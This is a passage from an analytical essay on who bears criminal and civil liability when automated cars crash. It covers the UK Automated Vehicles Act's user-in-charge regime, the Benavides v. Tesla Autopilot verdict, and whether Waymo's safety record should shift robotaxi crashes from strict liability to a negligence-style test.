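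To claim the immunity, he must prove that he was the user-in-charge, which he can do, and that the transition period had not ended, which he can't. Losing the immunity doesn't make him guilty, because the prosecution still has to prove careless driving. But under section 49, the law applies to him as it would to a driver who behaved as he did. He sat at the controls for fourteen seconds with an alarm sounding and touched nothing, which a court would probably call careless.

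His one remaining argument is that the car must also deal safely with a user who fails to respond, which under the lane-keeping rules means stopping safely. If it breached that requirement by driving on into the lorry, and the breach caused the crash, he regains his immunity. He needs only enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. His position is weaker if the car met every requirement, for example if it slowed to a stop in its lane and another car ran into it.

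In either case he will depend on the car's records of when the software was driving and when it issued the demand. The Law Commissions recommended storing this kind of data for insurance claims and keeping it for 39 months, because injured people have three years to sue. The company that made the software may well hold the records, and it has reason to prefer a finding that the human was in charge.

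In the original crash, the driver would have been immune throughout, apart from any penalty for looking at his phone. A transition demand comes only when the software detects a problem, and it never detected the lorry, so he would have had no warning.

The handover from the software to the driver is the weakest part of the scheme. The government checks whether the software can drive, but nobody has to check whether a particular driver can stop watching a film and understand the traffic on a wet motorway within ten seconds. In its call for evidence, the department was still asking how safely people resume control, whether to set a minimum time and whether users need training. A draft UN regulation on automated driving leaves the manufacturer to justify the length of the handover, and the government's draft safety principles don't cover handovers.

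### Who answers instead

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, which is responsible for how the car drives and for making sure it still passes the test throughout its life. A public register names the entity for each authorisation. The entity must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. Taxis and delivery vehicles that drive with no responsible person inside also need a licensed operator to oversee the journey.

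The company does not, however, become liable for the driver's offences. If the software does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" under the Act. The minister can then fine the company, order it to fix the problem or compensate road users, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The minister can impose the fine without proof that the company was careless, and regulations will cap the amount, possibly as a share of turnover. A human who kills someone by dangerous driving can be imprisoned for life, while a company whose software drives the same way faces a fine and perhaps the loss of its authorisation.

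Part of the driver's criminal liability has therefore disappeared. That seems right, because excusing the driver doesn't make the company blameworthy. But the company commits a crime if it withholds safety-relevant information from the regulator or provides false information about safety. The offence is more serious if someone dies or suffers serious injury. A manager nominated by the company shares the liability, unless they took all reasonable precautions. The Law Commissions wanted these offences because they thought existing crimes, such as fraud and corporate manslaughter, left gaps, and because the system depends on companies being candid.

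A company could still be honest but careless. Suppose it tested its software too little in the rain, told the regulator exactly what it had done, and received its authorisation anyway. If the software then kills someone in the rain, the company has committed no offence under these provisions, although it deserves some blame, and so perhaps does the regulator. Prosecutors could try corporate manslaughter, but there may well be no trial. The victim's family may still get an explanation, because the Act provides for inspectors who investigate serious incidents without assigning blame, as air crash investigators do. This ought to make companies more willing to share what they know, and it may do more than a prosecution to prevent further deaths.

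Compensation works differently. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims, who don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer may also have to pay for injuries to the person in the driving seat, which ordinary motor insurance normally doesn't cover. That person's own failings, such as not installing updates, can reduce the amount.

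The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the car's maker under product liability law. If the insurer can't prove negligence or a defect, it bears the cost and eventually passes it on to its policyholders. For a privately owned car with a user-in-charge, the registered keeper has to arrange the insurance. This is close to the ownership view, in which whoever keeps the car pays for the risk it creates, however good its software. A good record can lower the premium, but it doesn't affect whether the friend's medical bills are paid.

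### A comparison with Germany

Germany has let drivers hand over to software since 2017, but under its Road Traffic Act the person who switches on an automated driving function remains the driver. He may turn his attention away from the road, but he must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car prompts him to or when it should be obvious that the function can no longer cope. The man who saw the lorry and did nothing would therefore be in a much weaker position in Germany than in Britain. A good record lets a German driver relax, whereas the British Act would remove the duty to watch altogether. The registered keeper of a German car is generally liable without fault for injuries it causes to others, and compulsory insurance covers this liability. Since 2021 German law has also allowed vehicles with no driver in approved areas, under the supervision of a person who can switch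 them off remotely.

### Where things stand in 2026

The minister cannot authorise any car until the safety principles take effect. Lightwood, the responsible junior minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the principles would come before it for approval in 2027. The full set of rules should follow by late 2027, according to the summary of his letter to the House of Commons Transport Committee, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). Until then, nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge under the Act.

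Some parts of the Act take effect earlier. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that from 7 January 2027 companies may not use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to market cars to the British public unless the government has listed or authorised the cars as able to drive themselves. The Law Commissions had recommended making it a crime to sell an unauthorised car as self-driving. Drivers who believe the label may stop watching the road. Permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May 2026, and a week later the government invited companies to apply to run pilot services.

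Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September 2026. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the service did not use the new permits. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that this route requires a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. A photograph with the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands held ready. He is legally responsible for the software's mistakes even if its record is excellent. This is the control view in its plainest form, and it is hard on someone whose job is to sit still and wait for a rare error.

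By early September no operator in London had completed even the first stage of applying for a permit. Popa thinks the driver is there for legal rather than technical reasons. In *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) attributes the wider delay to infighting at Transport for London and a power struggle in City Hall, but also to trouble with the technology.

The national government grants the permits, but Transport for London must consent to any service in the city. It has promised guidance on how it will decide but has given no date. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) urges the agency to be demanding. The companies' safety claims rest on studies in American cities, and the committee is not convinced that the results will apply in London. Under the government's tenth draft principle,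 a company that wants to show that its car is as safe as a human driver should compare it with drivers who are representative of careful British drivers, in similar places and circumstances.

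## Benavides v. Tesla: a capable system and a distracted driver

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from work, about 100 miles from Boca Raton, Florida, to Key Largo. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for features that keep the car in its lane and a safe distance behind the car in front. He was supposed to watch the software, as London's robotaxi operators pay drivers to do. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone to an airline to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the young couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

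The two sides agree on most of the facts set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph on that road, and McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster. The car's sensors picked up the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car gave no audible alert and did not brake. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds at the speed he was driving.

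### How 33% of the fault became $243 million

Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial. On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. Tesla owed 33% of each amount, which came to $19.47 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, a total of $42.57 million. McGee's share, about $86 million, was not part of the judgment, and the amount he paid to settle is not public. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have tried to collect the whole $129 million from Tesla.

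The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. It imposed these on Tesla alone.

Percentages of fault also affect who can win such a case. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes killed the driver, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. A driver's carelessness can therefore free the maker from all liability when the driver is killed, but from only part of it when a bystander is killed.

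The case went to trial on strict liability, so the jurors could find against Tesla without finding it careless. The 33% therefore does not mean that they thought Tesla deserved a third of the blame. The punitive damages are the part of the verdict that depends on blame. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group that supports Tesla's appeal, notes that Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for punitive damages. It complains that the jurors made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability.

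### Design, warnings and marketing

The victims' lawyers said the design was defective in three ways. Drivers could switch Autopilot on almost anywhere, although the owner's manual told them to use its steering only on highways and limited-access roads. McGee was on a two-lane country road. The car checked drivers' attention by sensing their hands on the wheel, when it could have watched their eyes with a camera. Its emergency braking ignored obstacles outside its lane, such as the Tahoe.

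Tesla (2025) answered these points in a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict. Of the more than 70 models that offered driver assistance in 2019, only one, a Cadillac, restricted it to particular roads, and only four used a camera to monitor the driver. Tesla said that no car then on sale could have avoided the crash, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. The sensors had detected the Tahoe only in a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and couldn't apply the brakes.

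That is a good answer on braking but a weaker one on monitoring. Tesla stresses that the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, as evidence that he was driving. The same reading is also evidence that the hands-on-wheel check could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one feeling around on the floor for his phone.

Tesla had more evidence in its favor on warnings. McGee had to use the touchscreen to accept Autopilot's limitations before he first used its steering, and a message repeated the main ones every time he switched it on. Tesla counts one audible and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. One of them, 66 seconds before the crash, told him that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The District Court records no further warning until Autopilot shut itself off less than two seconds before impact.

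The victims' lawyers objected that the manual was available only on the car's screen and was hard to find there. Tesla replied that McGee never opened it, so different wording could not have helped. Judge Beth Bloom thought the manual's warnings were more like instructions, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*.

The argument over marketing began with the name "Autopilot". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, found it misleading because it suggests that the driver isn't in control. Other carmakers generally preferred words like "assist". Tesla had told viewers in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had credited the car with "superhuman sensors". Tesla answered that Musk's boldest remarks were about future cars, that he had said Autopilot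 did not account for stop signs, and that McGee never heard or read any of his statements.

### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict. According to Insurance Journal, she found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla, which had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before trial, appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

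The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, which they say deter useful innovation. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied that cap to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters would apply it only to Tesla's $42.57 million share, which allows up to $127.71 million.

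Tesla also relies on another Florida case, about a 2019 crash that killed a Model 3 driver. Capriel (2025), in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, reports that a state appeals court refused to allow punitive damages because the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury. The court gave weight to evidence that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards, so the system's quality counted against blaming Tesla.

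The appeal is pending, and no jury has decided another fatal Autopilot case since the verdict. Tesla has settled several. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire engine stopped across a California motorway, killing the driver, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The judge in that case had already called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraud claim to go ahead.

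### Advertised, actual and verified competence

A system's advertised competence is what its seller leads people to expect of it, and its actual competence is what it can do, whether or not anyone has measured it. In 2019 Tesla led people to expect a car that could nearly drive itself. The car could actually keep to a marked lane, follow the car in front, and sometimes brake for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but it couldn't stop for a stop sign.

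The system's verified abilities were narrower still. Tesla explained in its own motion that NHTSA had tested emergency braking and collision warnings against the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that such systems could not handle crashes in the dark, at high speed or into the side of a vehicle. McGee's crash met all three conditions. Tesla, which was selling the system, claimed in a safety report that its cars were far safer with Autopilot than without it. But Autopilot was meant for highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so the comparison is of little use to a buyer unless it covers the same kinds of road.

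On the competence view, then, McGee kept all of his responsibility, because no independent party had checked that the car could drive without him and he had no immunity like that of a British user-in-charge.

Tesla seems to deserve blame, within limits, for trust that it encouraged. An advertisement, like a certificate, gives the driver a reason to stop watching the road, but without the checking that would make it a good reason. A company that encourages drivers to trust a system beyond what anyone has verified has done something wrong, separate from any mistake the driver makes.

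Musk came close to stating the competence view two days before the crash. He said that monitoring the driver makes sense while a system is no more reliable than a human, but doesn't help much once the system is dramatically better. He expected Tesla to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least six more months. The principle is reasonable, but the company selling the car is the wrong judge of when it applies. That company also controls much of the evidence. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims' lawyers did not exist.

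A maker is responsible only for trust it caused, and the evidence here is mixed. There is no sign that McGee saw the commercial. He testified that his beliefs came from information on the vehicle, and that he had probably watched videos online, including one of drivers with their hands off the wheel. He knew that the car would not stop at signs, but he thought it "would stop and not hit" a parked car.

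The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that this kind of liability punishes the wrong companies, because Tesla might have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance at all, which would lead to more deaths. This is a serious objection to the claim that Tesla should have fitted more technology. It has less force against liability for overselling, because a company can stop overselling and keep the feature. After a California judge ruled in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers, Tesla agreed to drop it, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*.

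### Why good software makes a poor supervisor

On most days, a driver who watches software that almost never fails has nothing to correct, and he gradually learns that he can look away. The chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes, has said that people become complacent when they perceive a highly automated system as very reliable. NHTSA similarly concluded in 2024 that Autopilot gave drivers confidence by doing much of the driving but did little to make sure they were paying attention. In every generation of Tesla's hardware, the agency found crashes in which the driver reacted late or not at all.

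One weakness of these findings is that attentive drivers avoid most crashes, so investigators who start from crashes will mostly find inattentive drivers, even if Autopilot made nobody less attentive. A better test would compare how often similar drivers look away with the system on and off, and the two sides in the Benavides case disagreed about what that comparison would show. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, blamed the crash on complacency and confusion, but conceded that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot and that she had no study showing that its name confused users. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that a small but worrying minority, 47 of 675 drivers (about 7%), thought the car could drive itself.

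Driving with software can be safer even when the driver is less attentive. Suppose an alert driver without software misses 1 hazard in 100, and a driver who trusts his software misses 30% of the hazards it leaves to him. If the software handles 95 hazards in 100, he misses 1.5 of the remaining 5, which is more than the alert driver misses. If it handles 99, he misses 0.3, which is fewer, though he is no more attentive than before. But if the software can't deal with stop signs at all, he misses 30 stop signs in every 100, however good it is at everything else.

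McGee's case seems to show how a system's uneven competence can cause harm. He had driven through that junction dozens of times, and the car had stopped there only because he braked, so he knew he couldn't rely on it to stop by itself. If the software made him less attentive, it did so by steering well for the rest of the journey.

### The driver who agreed to watch

Tesla's best reply is that McGee was an adult who had agreed to supervise the car. He testified that he knew before the crash that reacting to a stop sign was his job, not the car's. He chose to use Autopilot, to speed and to reach for the phone. People keep harder promises than this one, and it would be condescending to treat him as a victim of the name "Autopilot". Complacency is also a better excuse for a driver whose attention drifts than for one who puts his head below the dashboard at 62 mph.

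This shows that McGee deserves blame, and he has hardly denied it. But it does not clear Tesla, because more than one party can be to blame. The couple beside the Tahoe also had not agreed to any risk.

Tesla also knew more about McGee than most makers know about their customers. In the three months he owned the car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for inattention, including once on the final journey. He could end a lockout by shifting into park and back into drive, and he often did so immediately. One of the victims' experts argued that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, and Cummings thought the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended McGee's use of Autopilot that day. Tesla calls this speculation, and it may be right about that night. Still, a driver's promise to pay attention is a good reason to let him start using Autopilot, but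 a much weaker reason to let him continue after he has broken it 23 times.

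## A robotaxi safer than human drivers: should its maker pay for every crash?

McGee was at the wheel of his Tesla, so the jury could divide the fault between him and the maker. A robotaxi has no driver to share the fault, or to need the immunity that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives the person in the driving seat. Waymo develops the software and runs the taxi service, so it should answer for its cars under both the control view and the ownership view. The competence view may not support this, because those cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

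In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child in Santa Monica, California, according to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 in the morning the Waymo, empty after dropping off a passenger outside an elementary school, turned left into 24th Street. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in a queue and hurried across the road in front of that car, into the Waymo's path. The Waymo, which had been travelling at 17 mph, braked, knocked her down and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

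In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph. But the comparison presumably assumes that the human was also driving at 17 mph, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) raises the question of whether the car should have been going that fast. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* suggests that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. That doesn't follow from its speed of 17 mph, since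 a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could gently accelerate to 17 mph within 30 feet.

If the car had been going 15 mph instead of 17, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her. Steady braking over a given distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes the square from 289 to 36, a drop of 253, and the square of 15 is only 225. Waymo's imaginary human driver, who slows from 17 mph to 14, takes 93 off the square. If that driver had already slowed to 10 mph because of the children, the impact would have been at under 3 mph. These are rough sums from rounded speeds, but they suggest that the company chose a comparison that favours it, since the comparison measures how well the car reacted and leaves out how carefully it approached.

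In June Waymo published a new model of a "careful and competent" human driver, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). The 14 mph figure came from the older model. Neither federal agency appears to have reached a conclusion about the crash.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 Waymo would have expected from human drivers. With so few crashes, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 would be 85% fewer than 58.

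Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, using crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA. They publish the data so that others can repeat the calculation, and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods. Waymo also worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a study of 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. This is much better evidence than Tesla's comparison of Autopilot on highways with ordinary driving elsewhere. It comes close to verified competence, though Waymo was involved in all of it.

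The comparison group is every human driver on the same kinds of road in the same counties, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. This limit probably doesn't change the conclusion. If impaired and distracted drivers cause half of all serious crashes in a tenth of the miles, the other drivers would have had about 32 over Waymo's distance, and Waymo's 3 would still be 91% fewer. Waymo also raises the human figure for minor injuries, because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction becomes about 74%.

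The figures also leave out freeways, and the five cities get hardly any snow. The human benchmark adjusts for which parts of a city the cars use but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, republishes the company's account of two new studies meant to address this. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. These limits matter little to a passenger in Phoenix, but they matter to a regulator deciding whether to allow the cars in a snowy city or on a freeway at night.

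A crash record also leaves out mistakes that happen not to hurt anyone. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo told NHTSA it had finished repairing the software on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date. The agency opened an inquiry into the repair in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. It had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

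This is clearly uneven competence. A car that is excellent at junctions may not know to stop for a school bus, as almost any licensed driver does. The 271 million miles can't show how well the cars do this, because only a tiny fraction involved a stopped school bus.

### How many miles prove that a car kills fewer people

Waymo says its cars haven't driven far enough to test whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Deaths are rare even among bad drivers, so Waymo counts them together with serious injuries.

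Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles and nobody dies. If the true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. If *r* were higher than about 3/*n*, the chance of a record with no deaths would be below 5%, so 3/*n* is the approximate upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence.

NHTSA's recent estimates for the United States are between about 1.1 and 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet must drive 250 million miles without a death before the upper bound on its death rate falls to 1.2, or 273 million before it falls to 1.1. One death along the way raises the 3 in the calculation to about 4.7, and the distance needed to reach 1.2 to roughly 395 million miles. The national rate also includes rural highways, where Waymo's published comparison doesn't apply, so a fair target for city streets would be different.

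Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test. It would be expected to cause 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of causing none. Testing for injuries takes far fewer miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where its cars drive. A fleet with no injury crashes could be shown to beat that rate in under a million miles.

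Early comparisons did not account for this problem. In *The Reasonable Computer*, the law professor Ryan Abbott (2018) noted that the first known death on Tesla's Autopilot came after about 130 million miles, while human drivers cause about one death per 100 million. But one death in that distance is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion, so the comparison could not show which was safer. The Autopilot figure also reflected human supervision.

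New software makes the problem worse. The car in Santa Monica was using the fifth generation of Waymo's system, and the company is now introducing the sixth, but its published record combines the generations. Waymo says, correctly, that this is normal in road safety research and that splitting the record would leave too little data. But a new generation driving five million miles a week would need almost a year without a death before its own record could show that it kills no more people than human drivers do.

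### What a good record does in a product liability case

Strict product liability does not usually make a maker pay for every crash, because the victim still has to prove a defect. Abbott quotes the best-known early argument for the rule, from Justice Roger Traynor's opinion in a 1944 California Supreme Court case about a Coca-Cola bottle that broke in a waitress's hand. Traynor wrote that such injuries may be occasional and random, but the risk of them is constant and general, so protection against them should be too. He thought the manufacturer was in the best position to provide it.

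Traynor's reasoning suits robotaxis well. No engineer at Waymo could have known that a car would hit this girl, but the company could estimate how many children its cars would hit in 271 million miles. It can include the cost of those injuries in its fares, whereas the girl's parents can't spread the cost of her broken leg across other people. Courts later added that strict liability gives sellers a reason to make products safer. These reasons apply as much to a maker with an excellent safety record as to one with a poor record, though the safer maker has less to pay.

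American courts use two main tests for defective design. Under one, the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A good safety record works against the maker under this test, because people who read that robotaxis have 95% fewer serious crashes will expect them to stop for children. The test also fits bystanders badly, since a nine-year-old crossing the road hasn't bought anything and may have no expectations about automated braking.

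The other is the reasonable-alternative test, usually called risk-utility because it weighs the danger of a design against the drawbacks of a safer one. A maker's overall record has little bearing on that. Suppose the girl's lawyer argues that the car should slow to 10 mph near a school at drop-off time. Over 300 feet, this would add about eight seconds to a passenger's trip. The court has to decide whether the injuries prevented would justify that delay, and the car's skill at junctions is irrelevant to that decision. The record would matter if Waymo could use it to show that slowing down had caused more rear-end crashes.

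If Waymo launches in Munich as planned, the EU's new product liability directive will apply. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, however anxious or over-trusting a particular passenger may be. Courts must take account of recalls and other interventions by safety authorities, which in Waymo's case would include those over school buses. If the maker controls updates after sale, it is liable for defects that those updates introduce. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume that the defect exists if the victim shows that it is likely.

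Under the directive, a record of 95% fewer serious crashes helps the maker only as general evidence that the car meets a high standard. The record can also hurt the maker, because the directive presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, and this presumption will probably be most useful to victims of cars that hardly ever malfunction. If a car has stopped at 10,000 red lights in a row and drives through the next one, a court may easily conclude that something went wrong.

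### Judging the car as if it were a driver

Abbott thinks this treatment of good machines is backwards. If a human taxi driver hits someone, the victim has to prove negligence, but if a computer driver does, it counts as a product and strict liability applies. A business choosing between a human and an equally safe machine therefore has a reason to choose the human, even though replacing people with safer machines would save lives.

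He proposes that when a supplier can show that its autonomous machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the machine by negligence, looking at what it did and ignoring how its makers designed it. The supplier would pay only if a careful human in the same position would have avoided the crash. This makes the competence view a legal rule, since proof of reliability changes which test courts apply to the supplier.

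Abbott imagines two cars, one driven by a person and one by a computer, that each drive 10 billion miles. The person kills someone every 100 million miles and the computer every billion, so together they kill 110 people. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total only to 101, while replacing the person with a second, unimproved computer reduces it to 20. Abbott concludes that once machines are safer than people, it is worth weakening the incentive to improve them if this gets more of them on the road.

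He also argues that once computers are safer than people and practical to use, courts should judge people by what a computer would have done. Someone who still drives could then be liable despite doing their best, so human drivers would in effect face strict liability. Much later, when better machines are common, he thinks courts should compare computers with other computers.

Waymo might find Abbott's condition harder to meet than it looks. The machine must be safer than a *reasonable* person, but Waymo's crash record compares its cars with the average one. Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, has suggested a simpler condition. According to *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024), he would impose no liability if a self-driving car is measured to be at least twice as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars would pass that easily, but a victim of their worst driving might then get nothing.

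Abbott's test is better than Geistfeld's because it looks at each act separately, so a good average can't excuse a bad mistake. That is the right result for a system with uneven competence. A careful human doesn't drive past a school bus with its lights flashing or into a closed construction site. If a Waymo hurt someone by doing so, the company would have to pay under Abbott's test, however well its cars drive elsewhere.

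The Santa Monica crash is harder. If a court judges only the braking, Waymo did better than a careful human and owes nothing. But a careful human might have been driving at 10 mph, so Waymo pays if the court also judges the approach. Courts usually consider the approach when they judge human drivers, so Abbott's test is workable. But the company will often have the better data and the better model, and it will prefer that the court consider only what happened after the child appeared.

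### Who pays for 200 crashes

Suppose a company's robotaxis cause 200 crashes in a year while driving 250 million miles, and each crash costs its victim $100,000. If the company has to pay for every crash, whether or not the car was defective, it owes $20 million. Under Abbott's rule, it pays only for crashes in which the car drove worse than a careful human would have. If there were 40 of those, the company owes $4 million, and the other 160 victims or their insurers bear the remaining $16 million.

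**Incentives.** Suppose the company could prevent 80 of the 160 blameless crashes by fitting a better sensor to the fleet for $3 million. Those crashes would have cost $8 million, so it should fit the sensor. If the company pays for every crash, fitting the sensor saves it $5 million overall. Under Abbott's rule, it would spend the $3 million and save nothing, because it would not have paid for those crashes anyway.

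In an ordinary negligence claim, a court might find it careless to turn down a $3 million sensor that prevents $8 million of harm. Abbott's version would not cover that choice, because it compares the car's driving with a human's and leaves the design out. He accepts that strict liability gives makers a stronger incentive to improve their products, but argues that makers would still want to avoid paying for the remaining crashes and that regulators could set minimum standards. A taxi company would also want to protect its reputation. These pressures are real, but most of the incentive to improve safety would have to come from them just when machines had become good enough to be everywhere.

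The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the choice between these rules also affects how much people do a risky activity such as driving. Under negligence, drivers who take reasonable care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they have no reason to consider those accidents when deciding how much to drive. Under strict liability, they pay for them all.

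Suppose our company considers keeping its empty cars circling the city so that passengers wait less. This would add 10 million miles and bring in $500,000 of extra profit before crash costs. At the fleet's usual rate, it would also cause 8 crashes, costing $800,000. If the company pays for every crash, it leaves the cars parked. Under Abbott's rule, it expects to pay for only 1.6 of the 8, or $160,000, so it sends the cars out, and society as a whole is $300,000 worse off.

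Abbott would reply that more robotaxi miles are often good because they replace human driving. This is his strongest point. If robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, each robotaxi mile reduces total injury crashes as long as it replaces more than 0.18 of a human-driven mile. Most paid trips probably replace that much, but miles spent circling empty mostly don't, and neither do trips that people would otherwise have made by train.

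But strict liability probably would not hold back a very safe fleet. Paying for all 200 crashes costs 8 cents a mile, compared with 1.6 cents under Abbott's rule, a difference of 32 cents on a five-mile ride. If the fleet's crash rate is 82% below that of humans, human drivers would have caused about 1,100 crashes over the same distance. If they were careless in 60% of those, they would owe $66 million, more than three times what the fleet pays under strict liability. Holding machines to a stricter rule than people discourages their use only while they are not much safer than people, and Abbott's own example is a machine ten times safer.

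Human drivers often can't pay what they owe, which helps Abbott's case. California requires them to insure for only $30,000 per injured person, and if every careless driver paid just that, the total would be about $20 million, the same as the fleet's. But it would be better to make human drivers carry more insurance. Germany's no-fault rule for car keepers treats a robotaxi no worse than a family car. Abbott wants to end the unequal treatment by requiring less of machines, at least at first, but the law could instead require more of people.

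The 160 uncompensated victims could say it is unfair to leave them with the bill, since they did nothing to deserve it and the company makes money from an activity that predictably injures people. The company could reply that its cars make them safer, because the cars have far fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. That is true of pedestrians as a group, but it is a poor answer to a pedestrian in hospital, particularly as compensating her would cost the passengers a few cents each.

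Abbott points out that consumers can buy insurance too. Drivers usually have some, but a child on foot has only the health cover her parents can afford. As with the malaria drug, a company can owe compensation without being to blame. A good safety record is a much stronger argument against punitive damages than against paying an injured person's hospital bill.

Abbott's proposal does have one real advantage for victims, which is that their claims would be easier to prove. InnovationAus' *A reasonable robot in the eyes of the law* reports his argument that product liability claims can be very difficult and costly to prove. A victim may need experts to examine the software and design a safer alternative, which isn't worth the expense for a small injury. Under Abbott's test, she could show video of the crash and ask whether a careful driver would have done the same. If only 30 of the 200 victims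 could afford to prove a defect, victims would receive $3 million in total under present law, less than under Abbott's rule. So the best alternative to his proposal is a rule that doesn't require a defect at all. British insurers already pay victims of self-driving cars on roughly that basis, and Choi notes that the American scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin have proposed a no-fault system for fully automated vehicles.

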